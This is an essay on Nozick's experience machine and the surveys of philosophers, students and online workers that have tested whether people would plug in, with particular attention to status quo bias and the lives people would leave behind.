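# Would you plug in? Surveys of philosophers and the public on Nozick's experience machine

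## Nozick's question and the answer philosophers assumed (1974 to 2009)

The experience machine is a thought experiment about what makes a life good for the person living it. In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device that gives people any experience they want while their bodies float in a tank. He asked whether readers would plug in, and expected them to say no. Over the next thirty-five years, many philosophers expected the same answer and concluded that pleasure cannot be the only thing that makes a life go well. Researchers began surveying other people on the question only in 2010.

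The passage is four paragraphs long and looks like a digression in a book of political philosophy. Fred Feldman remarks in *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) that it has still become perhaps the most widely discussed part of the book. Nozick ends the passage by arguing that we cannot reasonably claim that only an animal's feelings limit what we may do to it until we know what matters to people besides their experiences and can show that it does not apply to animals.

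### The machine of 1974 and the machine of 1989

In the 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate the brain so that the person seems to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. Customers choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then spend ten minutes or ten hours out of the machine's tank to choose the next two years. While inside, they believe that everything is really happening. Nozick then rules out some reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in as well, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after them. He asks readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in, and not to let a few moments of distress beforehand weigh against a lifetime of bliss.

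Nozick revised the thought experiment in *The Examined Life* (1989). The choice now covers the rest of the person's life. People forget that they entered the machine, so this knowledge cannot spoil their pleasures. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and an optional random device keeps some uncertainty in the experiences. Nozick asked whether plugging in would be the best life, or at least tie for best, and he ruled out comparisons with a life of torture.

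These details matter in surveys. The two-year spells in the 1974 scenario give people a reason to refuse that has little to do with reality, a problem the 1989 wording removes. When Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 scenario to first-year students, some of those who refused wrote that getting out every two years would be depressing, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. That is a fair answer, since dreading the exits would reduce the pleasure, but it doesn't address the choice between two kinds of life that Nozick intended.

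Forgetting creates another difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Christopher Belshaw, who pointed out that an ordinary person who suddenly rivals Proust and has scores of admirers would find it very odd. To maintain the illusion, the machine would have to change far more than one memory, and readers may then wonder whether the person enjoying the result is still the one who plugged in. Nozick could only ask readers to set aside their duties to others, and someone with small children may still refuse for their sake.

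Nozick gave three reasons for not plugging in. First, people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought someone who has been in the tank for a long time is not brave, kind, witty or any other sort of person, just "an indeterminate blob". He called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine limits people to a man-made reality, with no access to anything deeper.

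He then imagined changes to the machine that might remove the objection. A transformation machine would turn people into whoever they wished to be. A result machine would produce in the world whatever results they would have brought about themselves. Nozick was still disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us. He suggested that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, "in contact with reality". Philosophers still use the phrase, which means living among real events and people and being right about them, rather than only seeming to.

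The 1989 text also contains a case without technology. Nozick asks readers to imagine that their child will have a deeply satisfying life built on deceptions the child never discovers. Critics praise the child's art but snicker in private, the seemingly faithful partner has affairs, and the seemingly loving family feels only loathing. Few parents would wish for this, he says, however good it feels from the inside. The case is useful because a fear of electrodes can't explain the reaction. He also considers a shared machine that gives everybody a matching piece of the same illusion. He finds it perhaps less objectionable than the solitary kind, but still objectionable.

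### Theories of well-being

Well-being here means how good a life is for the person living it, as distinct from how moral or useful it is. A doctor who wears herself out in an epidemic may lead an admirable life that is not good for her. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain affect well-being. It is the best-known of the mental-state theories, which all hold that well-being depends only on how experiences feel from the inside. On these theories, winning a Nobel Prize improves the winner's life only through its effects on her experience, and a hallucination of winning that felt the same would improve it just as much. Nozick's machine can supply any feeling, so it challenges all mental-state theories, not only hedonism.

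Hedonism has two main rivals. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she actually gets what she wants. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

An objective list theorist can easily explain what is wrong with life in the tank. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp, writing on the blog Practical Ethics, says its occupant lacks true personal relationships, achievements, genuine autonomy and deep understanding. With so many goods missing, it is hard to tell from a refusal to plug in which of them mattered. Desire theorists usually reply that most people want a real life, so the machine would frustrate their desires. But some people would like to plug in, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that desire theory implies those people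 would be better off inside. Nozick did not rely on desire theory. He wrote that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important.

### The argument in steps

Weijers and Vanessa Schouten set out a careful version of the argument against hedonism in 2013, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) reproduce in a set of lecture slides. Slightly shortened, it runs:

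1. Judged by how it feels from the inside, life in the machine would be much better than life in reality.
2. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality.
3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to those people in itself, and not just as a means to something else.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to them in that way is that reality is good for people in itself.
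5. Hedonism allows only pleasure and pain to be good or bad for people in themselves, so hedonism is false.

Nozick stipulates the first step. The second is a factual claim that a survey can test directly, and later surveys using his scenario did find that majorities refused to plug in. Weijers and Nicholls admit that "the vast majority of reasonable people" is an arbitrary standard, but they think it is useful.

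A survey can also test the third step, though less directly. People could say no for reasons other than a concern for reality. Ben Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, collects some that critics have proposed: the machine might malfunction, the scientists might turn evil, or fundamentalist zealots might overrun the building. The story rules out such accidents, but readers do not always accept its stipulations, which philosophers call imaginative resistance. Others may be put off by the wires and the vat.

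The main suspicion in later research became status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things to stay as they are. Nozick's readers start out in the real world, so someone who loves truth and someone who merely dislikes change will both refuse to plug in. Researchers can try to separate the two motives by altering the vignette (the short written story participants read before answering) and seeing whether the answers change. If people refuse only when refusing means staying where they are, the third step is doubtful.

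No survey can establish the fourth step, which moves from what people value to what is valuable. Even a unanimous survey would show only what people value. Most people value wealth, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, but it does not follow that people who don't value it are mistaken. The argument therefore appeals to the best explanation and does not claim to be a strict proof, so a hedonist can respond by offering a better explanation.

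Some had done so before 2010. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that people acquire a desire to keep track of reality because having that desire tends to make them happy, and that this desire then shapes their intuitions about well-being. Crisp proposed an evolutionary story: early humans who cared about honesty were harder to deceive, and those who valued accomplishment hunted better and got a larger share of the goods. On either account, people would care about reality for itself even if only pleasure were good for them. Bramble answers that these critics must explain which intuitions about well-being remain credible if such explanations are accepted. The demand is fair, since the belief that pleasure is good presumably evolved too.

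Bramble also doubts that people's choices were ever a premise. He reads Nozick's argument as much shorter: plugging in would not be best for a person, hedonism implies that it would be, so hedonism is false. Asking "would you plug in?" only helps readers see that the first claim is true. If he is right, a survey should ask which life is better for the person living it, and a survey of what people would choose is at best indirect evidence. Feldman thinks the 1974 passage does not contain this argument, because Nozick writes there about what matters to us and never mentions welfare or value. The 1989 text favours Bramble, since Nozick calls the matter "a question of value" there. But in 1974 Nozick wrote that we learn that something besides experience matters to us by realizing that we would not use the machine, which is a claim about choices.

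### How settled the matter seemed

The New Statesman (2025) says hedonism has a very long history and quotes Crisp as saying that Nozick then comes along "and apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish". Bramble describes lectures and journal articles that begin by citing the machine to dismiss hedonism, then move on to the theories that the lecturers and writers take seriously. Weijers listed scholars who had stated or implied that the thought experiment was a knockdown refutation of hedonism. The list has 28 names by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's count, including James Griffin, Peter Railton, Shelly Kagan, Nozick himself and Feldman, who is listed for a 2002 article. Weijers calls it just a sample.

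This confidence rested on little evidence. Nozick assumed that his readers would share his reaction, and Bramble judges that he was right, since even philosophers sympathetic to hedonism admitted feeling inclined to refuse. But in 1989 Nozick advised readers who would plug in to check whether their first impulse had been to refuse, before a theory changed their minds. He did not advise those who refused to check whether they were simply attached to the life they had.

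### Futures built for pleasure

The experience machine also comes up in arguments about what the long-term future should contain. Anyone who accepts hedonism and thinks the best future is the one with the most well-being has reason to want a hedonically optimized future, one arranged to give the minds in it, human or artificial, as much pleasure as possible. Nozick's argument challenges hedonism, but even if it succeeds, it shows only that pleasure is not all that matters and leaves open whether it is most of what matters. Nozick raised this possibility himself in 1989 and replied that happiness had played a small role in his own reflections, which is better evidence of his interests than of the value of happiness.

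Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued against such futures in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). He does not mention Nozick, but his cases closely resemble the experience machine. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would one day replace the joy of scientific discovery and be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky said he would make sure never to take them, because he thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone enjoys it. He would also be disturbed if people withdrew into simulations and fell in love with "mindless wallpaper", even if they never found out, and he thought that becoming a pleasure centre in a vat would waste humanity's potential. He presents these as his own values. He says Stock seemed surprised by his refusal, which suggests the answer was not obvious to everyone.

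The philosopher Nick Bostrom is much friendlier to pleasure. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he considers life in a "solved world", where superintelligent AI has made human effort unnecessary and people can reshape their own nature. He said in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024) that raw pleasure "might ultimately be the most important single thing", and that people who look down on it might change their minds after trying it. He would still add the appreciation of beauty and truth, then activities with goals that people set themselves, as golfers do, then purposes that come from other people and from traditions. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) objects that Bostrom suggests rich experiences might make up for a loss of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. According to Shortform's *PDF Summary* of the book, Bostrom discusses Nozick's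 machine by name and points out that convincing companions inside it might have to be beings with moral claims of their own.

People in Nozick's tank would seem to have novels, friendships and world peace, though none of it would be real. Some imagined futures leave out even these experiences. David Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, discusses "utilitronium", matter converted into intense undifferentiated bliss, and says the prospect appeals to almost no one. One reason he gives is that the bliss would not feel like one's own, whereas a person whose ordinary mood was permanently raised would keep most of her memories and values. Because utilitronium lacks such experiences as well as contact with reality, people's refusal to enter Nozick's machine doesn't show what they think of utilitronium.

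Even among machines that supply a rich apparent life there are large differences. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks four questions about any such machine:

- Are you alone in it, or are there other conscious people?
- How mistaken are your beliefs about the simulated world?
- How mistaken are they about the real world outside it?
- Once inside, are you aware of being there?

The question about the simulated world is the least familiar. Somebody in a simulation who believes there is milk in the fridge may be right about the simulated milk in the simulated fridge. A physicist in there might work out the laws that really govern her simulated surroundings, or the machine might feed her data that are false even about the simulation. Nozick's occupants take what they experience for the real world, and in 1989 he added that each is alone in a private illusion. He never said how wrong they are about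 the world they seem to live in, so his readers have to fill that in. A hedonically optimized future could also contain simulated people who have one another for company and know what they are. Unlike the man in the tank, they would be neither alone nor deceived about where they live.

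## De Brigard asks whether people would leave the machine (2010), and the dispute over what his answers mean

In *Mental Statism and the Experience Machine* (1994), Adam Kolber reversed Nozick's question, asking readers whether they would get off the machine if they were already connected. This is one way to tell a love of reality from a dislike of change. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, both questions set a more pleasant life in the machine against a less pleasant one in reality. If people's answers to Nozick's question reflect a concern for reality, a similar majority should choose reality when the question is reversed. If most people stay where they start, attachment to the starting point looks like the better explanation.

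Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord gave this kind of reasoning a general form in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Their main example was human intelligence. Many people think it would be bad to raise intelligence by technology and also bad to lower it. It would be quite a coincidence if the present level were the best one. Bostrom and Ord therefore argue that unless people who reject both changes can explain why the present level is best, we should suspect them of status quo bias. Some explanations are good, for instance that the change itself would be expensive or disruptive.

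Kolber's reversal differs slightly from Bostrom and Ord's. They keep the starting point and reverse the direction of the change, whereas Kolber keeps the two lives and changes which one the person starts in. But in both tests, a person who would refuse to move in either direction may be biased, or may have something to lose by moving.

### Four lives outside the machine

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, gave undergraduates a reversed version of Nozick's scenario and published their answers in 2010 in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*. In the Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday morning. He explains that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine by mistake and that your entire life so far has been a computer program.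 He apologizes and asks whether you want him to unplug you.

De Brigard varied what he told the students about their life outside the machine. He told one group nothing. A second group read that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. A fourth was warned only that life outside was "not at all like" the life they had experienced so far. Each group had 24 students, according to *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers's (2018) slides for a workshop on experimental philosophy.

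| Life outside the machine | Chose reality | Stayed in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 54% | 46% |
| Not described, but nothing like the present life | 41% | 59% |
| Maximum-security prison | 13% | 87% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

In a group of 24, the percentages choosing reality correspond to 13 students for the undescribed life, 3 for prison and 12 for Monaco. The 59% doesn't fit a group of that size (14 out of 24 would be 58%), so the fourth group was probably slightly larger or smaller. The Chronicle quotes a description of the students as having "no previous exposure to philosophy", while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them philosophy students. Beginners in a first philosophy course would fit both descriptions.

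De Brigard reasoned that most of the students should have left the machine regardless of what awaited them outside if they cared about reality above all, and that nearly all should have left for Monaco if they cared only about pleasure. But Monaco attracted no more of them than a life they knew nothing about. He concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have been living, whether real or virtual. This reluctance would also explain why Nozick's readers refuse to enter the machine, in which case their refusal is no evidence that they value contact with reality.

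De Brigard (2025) maintains his position in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adding risk aversion to status quo bias as a reason people refuse Nozick's offer. He also points to Second Life, an online virtual world whose users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. The chapter's title is much stronger than the evidence for it. If people refuse the machine out of habit or caution, their refusal shows neither that they value reality nor that they are indifferent to it. Second Life is also a poor parallel, because its users know they are in it and meet real people there.

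### The trouble with the 13%

The best-known figure from the study is the 13% who chose reality when they imagined already being inside the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article cites it alongside the large majority who turn down Nozick's machine, but doesn't mention that reality in this scenario meant life in a maximum-security prison. Omitting the prison makes the figure misleading, because plenty of people who care a great deal about reality would rather not spend the rest of their lives in a cell. Nozick had ruled out comparisons with a life of torture for much the same reason.

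De Brigard never gave any of his groups Nozick's own question, so a comparison needs answers from another study. In a note to *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers compared the 3 students out of 24 who chose prison with his own students, 84% of whom had refused Nozick's offer. He called the difference certainly large but said that nobody could tell how much of it came from the different samples and conditions. He did not mention that the prison scenario was the most extreme version. When life outside the machine was not described, 54% chose reality, which reduces the gap from about 71 percentage points to about 30.

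In Weijers's defence, the prison version is the only one in which choosing reality clearly means giving up pleasure, as turning down Nozick's machine does. But none of the four versions exactly reverses Nozick's case. Nozick compared bliss in the machine with ordinary life outside, while De Brigard's students were asked to imagine that their own ordinary lives were in the machine. Students told nothing about life outside had little reason to expect less pleasure there, yet 46% chose to stay. Anybody who gives reality even a little weight should lean towards leaving when pleasure is equal. The results for the undescribed life and for Monaco are therefore much better evidence for De Brigard than the 13% is.

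Another objection is that De Brigard reversed the status quo bias without removing it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, follows Weijers in pointing out that the machine is now the status quo, so any preference for the familiar favours staying in it. Reversing the starting point is the right way to test whether it affects people's answers, but the reversed question is no better than Nozick's for finding out what people would choose without the bias. Neither status quo bias nor risk aversion can explain why the 13 students left for a life they knew nothing about. Curiosity might, but a concern for reality is the more obvious explanation.

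Rowland also thinks the results support the view that pleasure and reality are both good for people, with pleasure counting for more. This would explain why 87% preferred the machine to prison but only 50% preferred it to Monaco. The difference is too big to put down to chance, even with 24 students in each group. But it shows only that students cared what life outside would be like, and prison takes away freedom and safety as well as pleasure. Rowland's view has more trouble explaining the Monaco result, because life there is real and presumably more pleasant too, so a person who values both should leave the machine, and half the students didn't.

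Something else was keeping them in, and the fourth version is De Brigard's most direct evidence that it was attachment to the status quo. He added only the warning that life outside would be nothing like their present life, and the share who stayed rose from 46% to 59%. His theory predicts this rise, but a 13-point difference between two very small groups could easily arise by chance.

### Leaving people behind

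Basil Smith replied to De Brigard in *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011). He complained that the groups were too small, that De Brigard gave too little information about his procedure and that all the participants were students. His more interesting objection was that De Brigard's students had to consider leaving everybody they had ever known. Nozick, by contrast, doesn't say whether people who plug in will still seem to have their old friends, so his readers can assume that they will. Smith argued that wanting to hold on to people and places one values is rational, and so not a bias.

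This explanation fits De Brigard's numbers about as well as his own does. Weijers (2019) goes through the four versions in *There's No Place Like Home*. Leaving for either prison or Monaco means losing one's relationships and home, though prison offers less pleasure and Monaco more. When a version doesn't describe the life outside, some readers will assume that they lose everything and others won't. The warning in the fourth version removes this doubt, and both theories predict that it will keep more people in the machine.

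Smith ran experiments with a more varied group, from two countries and several settings. In one scenario, people who returned to reality would have to start afresh, making new relationships and getting used to a new place. According to Weijers, 71% stayed in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's closest version, and he thinks the extra emphasis on starting again may explain most of the difference. In Smith's other scenario, somebody has recreated the people and everything else in reality, so life would go on exactly as before. Weijers objects that people would then give up nothing by choosing reality, so even someone who thought it only slightly possible that reality matters would choose it. A large majority for reality would therefore be weak evidence of how much anyone values it.

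Weijers accepted that the loss of relationships may have made status quo bias look much larger than it was, but in the 2014 article he held that a real effect would remain. By 2018 he was less sure. He put the effect of the bias at around 25%, with question marks on both sides of the number, and wondered whether most or all of it came from people wanting to keep their relationships.

Smith's explanation oddly implies that people would stay for the sake of others who don't exist. In De Brigard's vignette the student's entire life has been a computer program, so the friends and relatives in it are presumably part of the program too. Staying for them is rational if the experience of a relationship is worth having even when the other person isn't real, but that supports the hedonist, and Nozick denied that experience was all that mattered. Weijers acknowledges the difficulty, writing that whether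 the preference is a bias may depend on whether relationships have to continue in reality or only in experience.

Weijers's 2018 study tried to measure how much relationships matter when people choose whether to enter a machine. Participants imagined riding a "hovertube" to town in 2062, having just been offered a permanent place in an experience machine. They had tried one before, and it had given them vastly more enjoyable and varied experiences, with some grief and struggle but no health problems and no awareness of being in a machine. Each machine serves one person, so they would meet no real people inside, only enhanced versions of their favourite people and some new ones. Weijers told them to ignore the effects on others, assume that the machines always work, and say which choice would be best for themselves.

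Weijers recruited 140 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 42% said they should accept. He regards the scenario as a clean version of Nozick's and finds the number impressive. It is much higher than the 16% of his students who had accepted Nozick's offer, but the participants, the wording and the question had all changed. This time he asked what would be best for the person choosing, which is closer to the question of well-being than "would you plug in?".

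A second group of 101 read the same story, with the addition that all their family, friends and dependants had already accepted places in machines of their own. The participants would never have contact with these people again, in reality or in a machine, but if they plugged in, it would seem to them that they did. In this group, 68% said they should accept. With groups of this size, the 26-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

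Weijers says that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because the share of people who would stay out of the machine fell from 58% to 32%. The percentages don't support a claim that exact, because they measure how many people chose each option, not how much each person values reality. The second story also changes more than relationships. If everyone you trust has chosen the machine, you have some reason to think it's a good choice, and you no longer have anyone to feel guilty about leaving, whatever the instructions say about ignoring other people. Still, the result counts against the idea that most refusals come from valuing reality for itself, since reality was just as real in the second story and far fewer people wanted to stay in it. The 32% who still chose reality did so even though nobody they knew was left there and they would be giving up a great deal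 of pleasure.

To find out what kind of person plugs in, Weijers also measured personality, health, well-being, politics, religion, experience with technology and other traits. In the first group, people were more likely to accept if they were more interested in virtual reality, had felt depressed during the past week or scored higher on closed-mindedness. The link with depression makes some sense, since a person whose real life is painful has more to gain. But Weijers had not corrected for the large number of variables he tried, and he called the exercise "fishing" himself. Neither depression nor interest in virtual reality made a significant difference in the second group. In both groups, people who described their social relationships as supportive and rewarding were somewhat more likely to plug in. This is easy to understand in the second group's scenario, where their friends have all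 gone and only the machine can seem to bring them back. In the first group's scenario, where their friends are still in the real world, it is the opposite of what we would expect if relationships keep people there, and it may well be a chance result of testing so many variables.

Weijers's 2019 slides add a case that he did not survey. Every other human is gone, and you can either stay in familiar surroundings or enter a machine that simulates your old relationships, with equal pleasure either way. He expects people to choose the simulated company and concludes that reality matters less to them than other people do. He may be right about the choice, but reality in this case contains no other people, so only someone with a very strong attachment to reality would prefer it.

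### Answers on paper and choices with consequences

Smith objected more broadly that a student filling in a form isn't facing the loss of the only life she has known, and can't fully put herself into the state of mind of someone who is. If so, no survey can test the experience machine, however large or varied its sample.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the distance from a real machine is an advantage. The research concerns what people judge to be valuable, not what they would do in a panic at the machine's door, and people judge value better when nothing frightening is happening. The reply to Smith's complaint about student samples is that the research aimed to check how philosophers had been using intuitions, not to find out what humanity thinks. Neither reply settles the matter. The careful form of the argument against hedonism refers to the vast majority of reasonable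 people, so it matters who answered. And if people answering a questionnaire are as calm and rational as the first reply suggests, it is strange that the same researchers find so much status quo bias in their answers.

Researchers cannot offer people real places in an experience machine, but they can offer real choices between what is true and what only seems true. Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte did this in an experiment they described in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*. Under their registered plan, *Red or Blue Pill?* (2023), participants made decisions for another participant, whom they knew as Alex. Alex was to receive two books by the economists Paul Milgrom and Al Roth, containing either handwritten notes to him from the authors or fakes that he could not tell from the originals. The participants knew that Alex preferred the originals.

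They then had to trade off the original notes against a cash bonus for Alex. The blog post *Gonzalo Arrieta defends his dissertation* (2024) quotes the reasoning behind the design. Alex didn't know the size of the bonus in advance, so he couldn't use it to work out which books he had. The bonus at which a participant no longer minded which books Alex got therefore measures how much better off she thought the originals made him, even though he would never know. For comparison, Arrieta and Bolte repeated the exercise for a case where Alex does find out.

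About 42% of participants valued the original notes equally whether or not Alex would know. Another 29% thought the notes did him less good if he never found out, but still some good. For 22%, only what Alex believed mattered. So roughly seven in ten were willing to give up some of another person's money to get him something real that would feel no different to him from a fake. The average participant also valued Alex's having accurate beliefs.

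This evidence avoids several of the problems with De Brigard's study. The participants were not giving up a life they were used to, no friends were at stake, and there was no tank to repel them. They couldn't gain by choosing the fakes, because the bonus would also have gone to Alex. But they knew that Alex wanted the originals, so they may have been respecting his wishes, which a desire-satisfaction theorist would approve of without valuing reality for its own sake. Some may have disliked taking part in a deception. The stakes were also small, and a person could give up a few dollars of Alex's money for a genuine inscription in a book and still think that he should take a lifetime of bliss in the machine.

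## Choosing for a stranger, equal pleasure and a pill (2011 to 2018)

De Brigard's reversed question moved any status quo bias from one side of the choice to the other. Dan Weijers wanted to remove it altogether, though he began with a reversal of his own. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013, accepted in 2011), he asks readers to imagine learning at a conference on the experience machine that they are in one. They swallow a blue pill and wake up in a reality much like the life they knew, only duller. Nearly all their friends and relatives are in machines or don't exist, and a few conversations with their father show that he isn't really the man they know as Dad. A red pill would return them to the machine with no memory of having left.

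Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine in this case than in Nozick's, but he gives no count. Smith's objection to De Brigard applies here too, because anyone who stays in reality loses almost everybody they know.

The paper is more useful on why we should expect status quo bias. People tend to value a gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. In one experiment that Weijers cites, students randomly received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling out a survey. Only about 10% accepted a free offer to swap, although roughly half should have preferred the other item. In another study, electricity customers with either a reliable, expensive service or a cheaper, less reliable one chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred the combination they already had, and 6% wanted what the other group had. Swapping a whole life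 is a much bigger matter than swapping a mug, so some caution is sensible. Weijers grants that the swap is risky but thinks people are also irrationally attached to the familiar.

### From your own life to a stranger's

In August 2012 Weijers handed out survey forms in four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student answered only one of seven scenarios. The main sequence of scenarios in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* starts with Nozick's 1974 version, and each later one is meant to remove one more source of distortion.

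Weijers first wrote a cleaner version of the choice for oneself. In all his own vignettes, as in his later hovertube story, the reader has already tried a machine and knows how enjoyable life in it is. In his next version, the offer goes to a stranger called Boris. Weijers thought people would judge more calmly when the life at stake wasn't their own.

In the final version, Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He now has to choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. The students got the same instructions as in the hovertube study, except that they had to say what would be best for Boris.

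| Scenario | Chose the machine | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's, for oneself | 16.5% (13 of 79) | |
| Cleaner version, for oneself | about 34% | +18 points |
| Cleaner version, for a stranger | 52.4% (43 of 82) | +18 points |
| For a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine | 54.5% (42 of 77) | +2 points |

Support for the machine rose 38 points in all, 36 of them from cleaning up the story and having students choose for a stranger. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either of those steps (one-tailed p = 0.008 and 0.015). The last step added only 2 points, and a rise at least that large would occur nearly half the time even if the change of story made no difference (p = 0.457). Yet this step removed the status quo from Boris's situation and gave him a history of pleasure in the machine and misery outside it, which should have pushed students towards the machine.

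An earlier round produced different results. In 2011 Weijers gave similar vignettes to first-year philosophy and business students at Victoria University of Wellington. Of these students, 48% (45 of 93) chose the machine for the ordinary stranger and 60% (75 of 124) chose it for the stranger who had spent half his life inside. The difference had a p-value of 0.051. The only difference in wording was that people in the 2011 machine still made autonomous decisions, while in 2012 it only felt to them as if they did. Combining the two rounds gives 50% and 58%, a gap that could still be due to chance. Weijers's 2018 workshop slides list steps of 16, 12 and 12 points, the last of which matches the 2011 round. Anyone working from the slides would therefore attribute much more influence to the status quo than the 2012 results support.

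The sample size for the last vignette also needs correcting. Rach Cosker-Rowland, who published her 2017 article under the surname Rowland, gives it as 82, but that is the number of students who answered the previous vignette, and no whole number out of 82 comes to 54.5%. A note in Weijers's article gives 77, and 42 out of 77 matches both the percentage and the p-value of 0.457. The same note wrongly gives 77 for Nozick's scenario too, which 79 students answered.

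Weijers attributes the 18-point rise for a stranger to reduced status quo bias. He may be right, but people may also be readier to gamble with someone else's life. The students also knew almost nothing about Boris except that he would enjoy himself. A student who would refuse the machine because she wants to become a doctor has no such ambition to consider when choosing for Boris. In Arrieta and Bolte's experiment with the books, participants knew what Alex wanted, and most gave up some of his money to get him the real thing.

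Weijers concludes only that his final scenario gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories. That seems right for the argument from majorities, because 45% is far short of the vast majority it requires. But 35 of the 77 students still thought Boris would be better off with a far less enjoyable life, and a hedonist has to explain why they thought so.

### The reasons students gave

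Weijers also asked the students to explain their choices briefly. Lorenzo Buscicchi reports in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that 34% of the 66 who turned down Nozick's machine showed imaginative resistance. For instance, they worried that the machine would break down or doubted that it would deliver the promised bliss. Weijers also counted answers that overlooked how unpredictable and surprising life would seem from the inside. Some students cited their responsibilities to others.

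Another 10% had what Weijers calls an overactive imagination, meaning they added unpleasant features to the story or exaggerated existing ones. His example is the answer that the machine seems scary or unnatural. Buscicchi objects that this is unfair to the students who said "unnatural", because Nozick himself gave the fact that the machine's world is man-made as a reason to stay out. Having to come out every two years put off 9%, and Weijers found the answers of 12% uninformative.

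If we exclude all of these answers, at least 35% of the refusals remain, or about 23 students. Refusals still outnumber the 13 acceptances, but by much less than the original 66 to 13, and a fair count would have to check the acceptances for mistakes too. Weijers admits that the stated reasons may not be the real ones, since people often decide by gut feeling and work out a justification afterwards. Some students who wrote about breakdowns may have cared about reality without finding the words for it, while others may have cited reality when they just disliked the idea of the tank.

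### The same story with equal pleasure

Cosker-Rowland thinks that even an unbiased version of Weijers's vignette couldn't show that people are hedonists. A hedonist would tell Boris to take the machine, but so might someone who holds Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism, her name for the view she found support for in De Brigard's results. If a person's real life is nothing but pain, loneliness and failure, and a machine is the only escape, we can think that this person should plug in and still believe that living in reality is good for people in itself.

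To fix this, Cosker-Rowland made the pleasure equal. In her version, half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and half in reality. He knows he will be just as happy whichever life he picks. The machine won't break, and both lives will be the same length. If he picks neither, he will die, so readers can't treat either life as the default. She put the story to 81 people on Mechanical Turk, and 73 (90%) said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or believed, against the instructions, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

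So 45% chose reality for Boris when it meant giving up a great deal of pleasure, and 90% did when he would lose none. One sample was New Zealand students and the other was online workers, and Cosker-Rowland also changed some other details. For example, she stressed the machine's safety, which ought to have made it more attractive. The difference in pleasure is still the obvious explanation for so large a gap, and it fits her view that many people care about reality but will trade it for enough pleasure.

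Philosophers had already proposed this comparison without running surveys. In 2006 Roger Crisp, a defender of hedonism, described two lives that feel exactly the same. One includes writing a great novel, making scientific discoveries, courage and love, while the other takes place in a machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, but most of us think otherwise. Eden Lin turned the comparison into an argument in *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016). He argues that the real life is higher in well-being, which it would not be if hedonism were true, so hedonism is false. Lin points out that nobody in the comparison moves from one life to another, so there is no status quo to prefer. The argument also doesn't depend on what anybody would choose.

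It has the same structure as Nozick's case of the deceived child, which compares lives that differ only in whether the experiences match reality. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply, as Buscicchi recounts, that morality distorts our judgment of such pairs. The person in the real world writes a novel that others can read, while the one in the machine contributes nothing to anyone, and we may mistake this moral difference for a difference in well-being. Cosker-Rowland told her participants to ignore the effects on Boris's family, friends and society, but Weijers's results with students show that people do not reliably follow such instructions.

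### The missing answer and the freebie problem

Cosker-Rowland's form did not let respondents answer that it makes no difference which life Boris picks, which is what a convinced hedonist would say. Buscicchi considers this mistake serious enough to undermine the whole study.

Cosker-Rowland had discussed the objection in a note, using the participants' written explanations. Only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. Most wrote, in effect, that reality matters in itself. She adds that people who saw no difference should have ticked the two boxes about equally often, so if there had been many of them, the machine would have received many more than eight votes.

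That last point is weaker than it looks because of what Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the freebie problem. No reasonable person is completely certain of a theory of well-being, so when pleasure is equal it would be foolish to turn down contact with reality as a free extra. Weijers made the same objection to Smith's scenario with the recreated friends and relatives.

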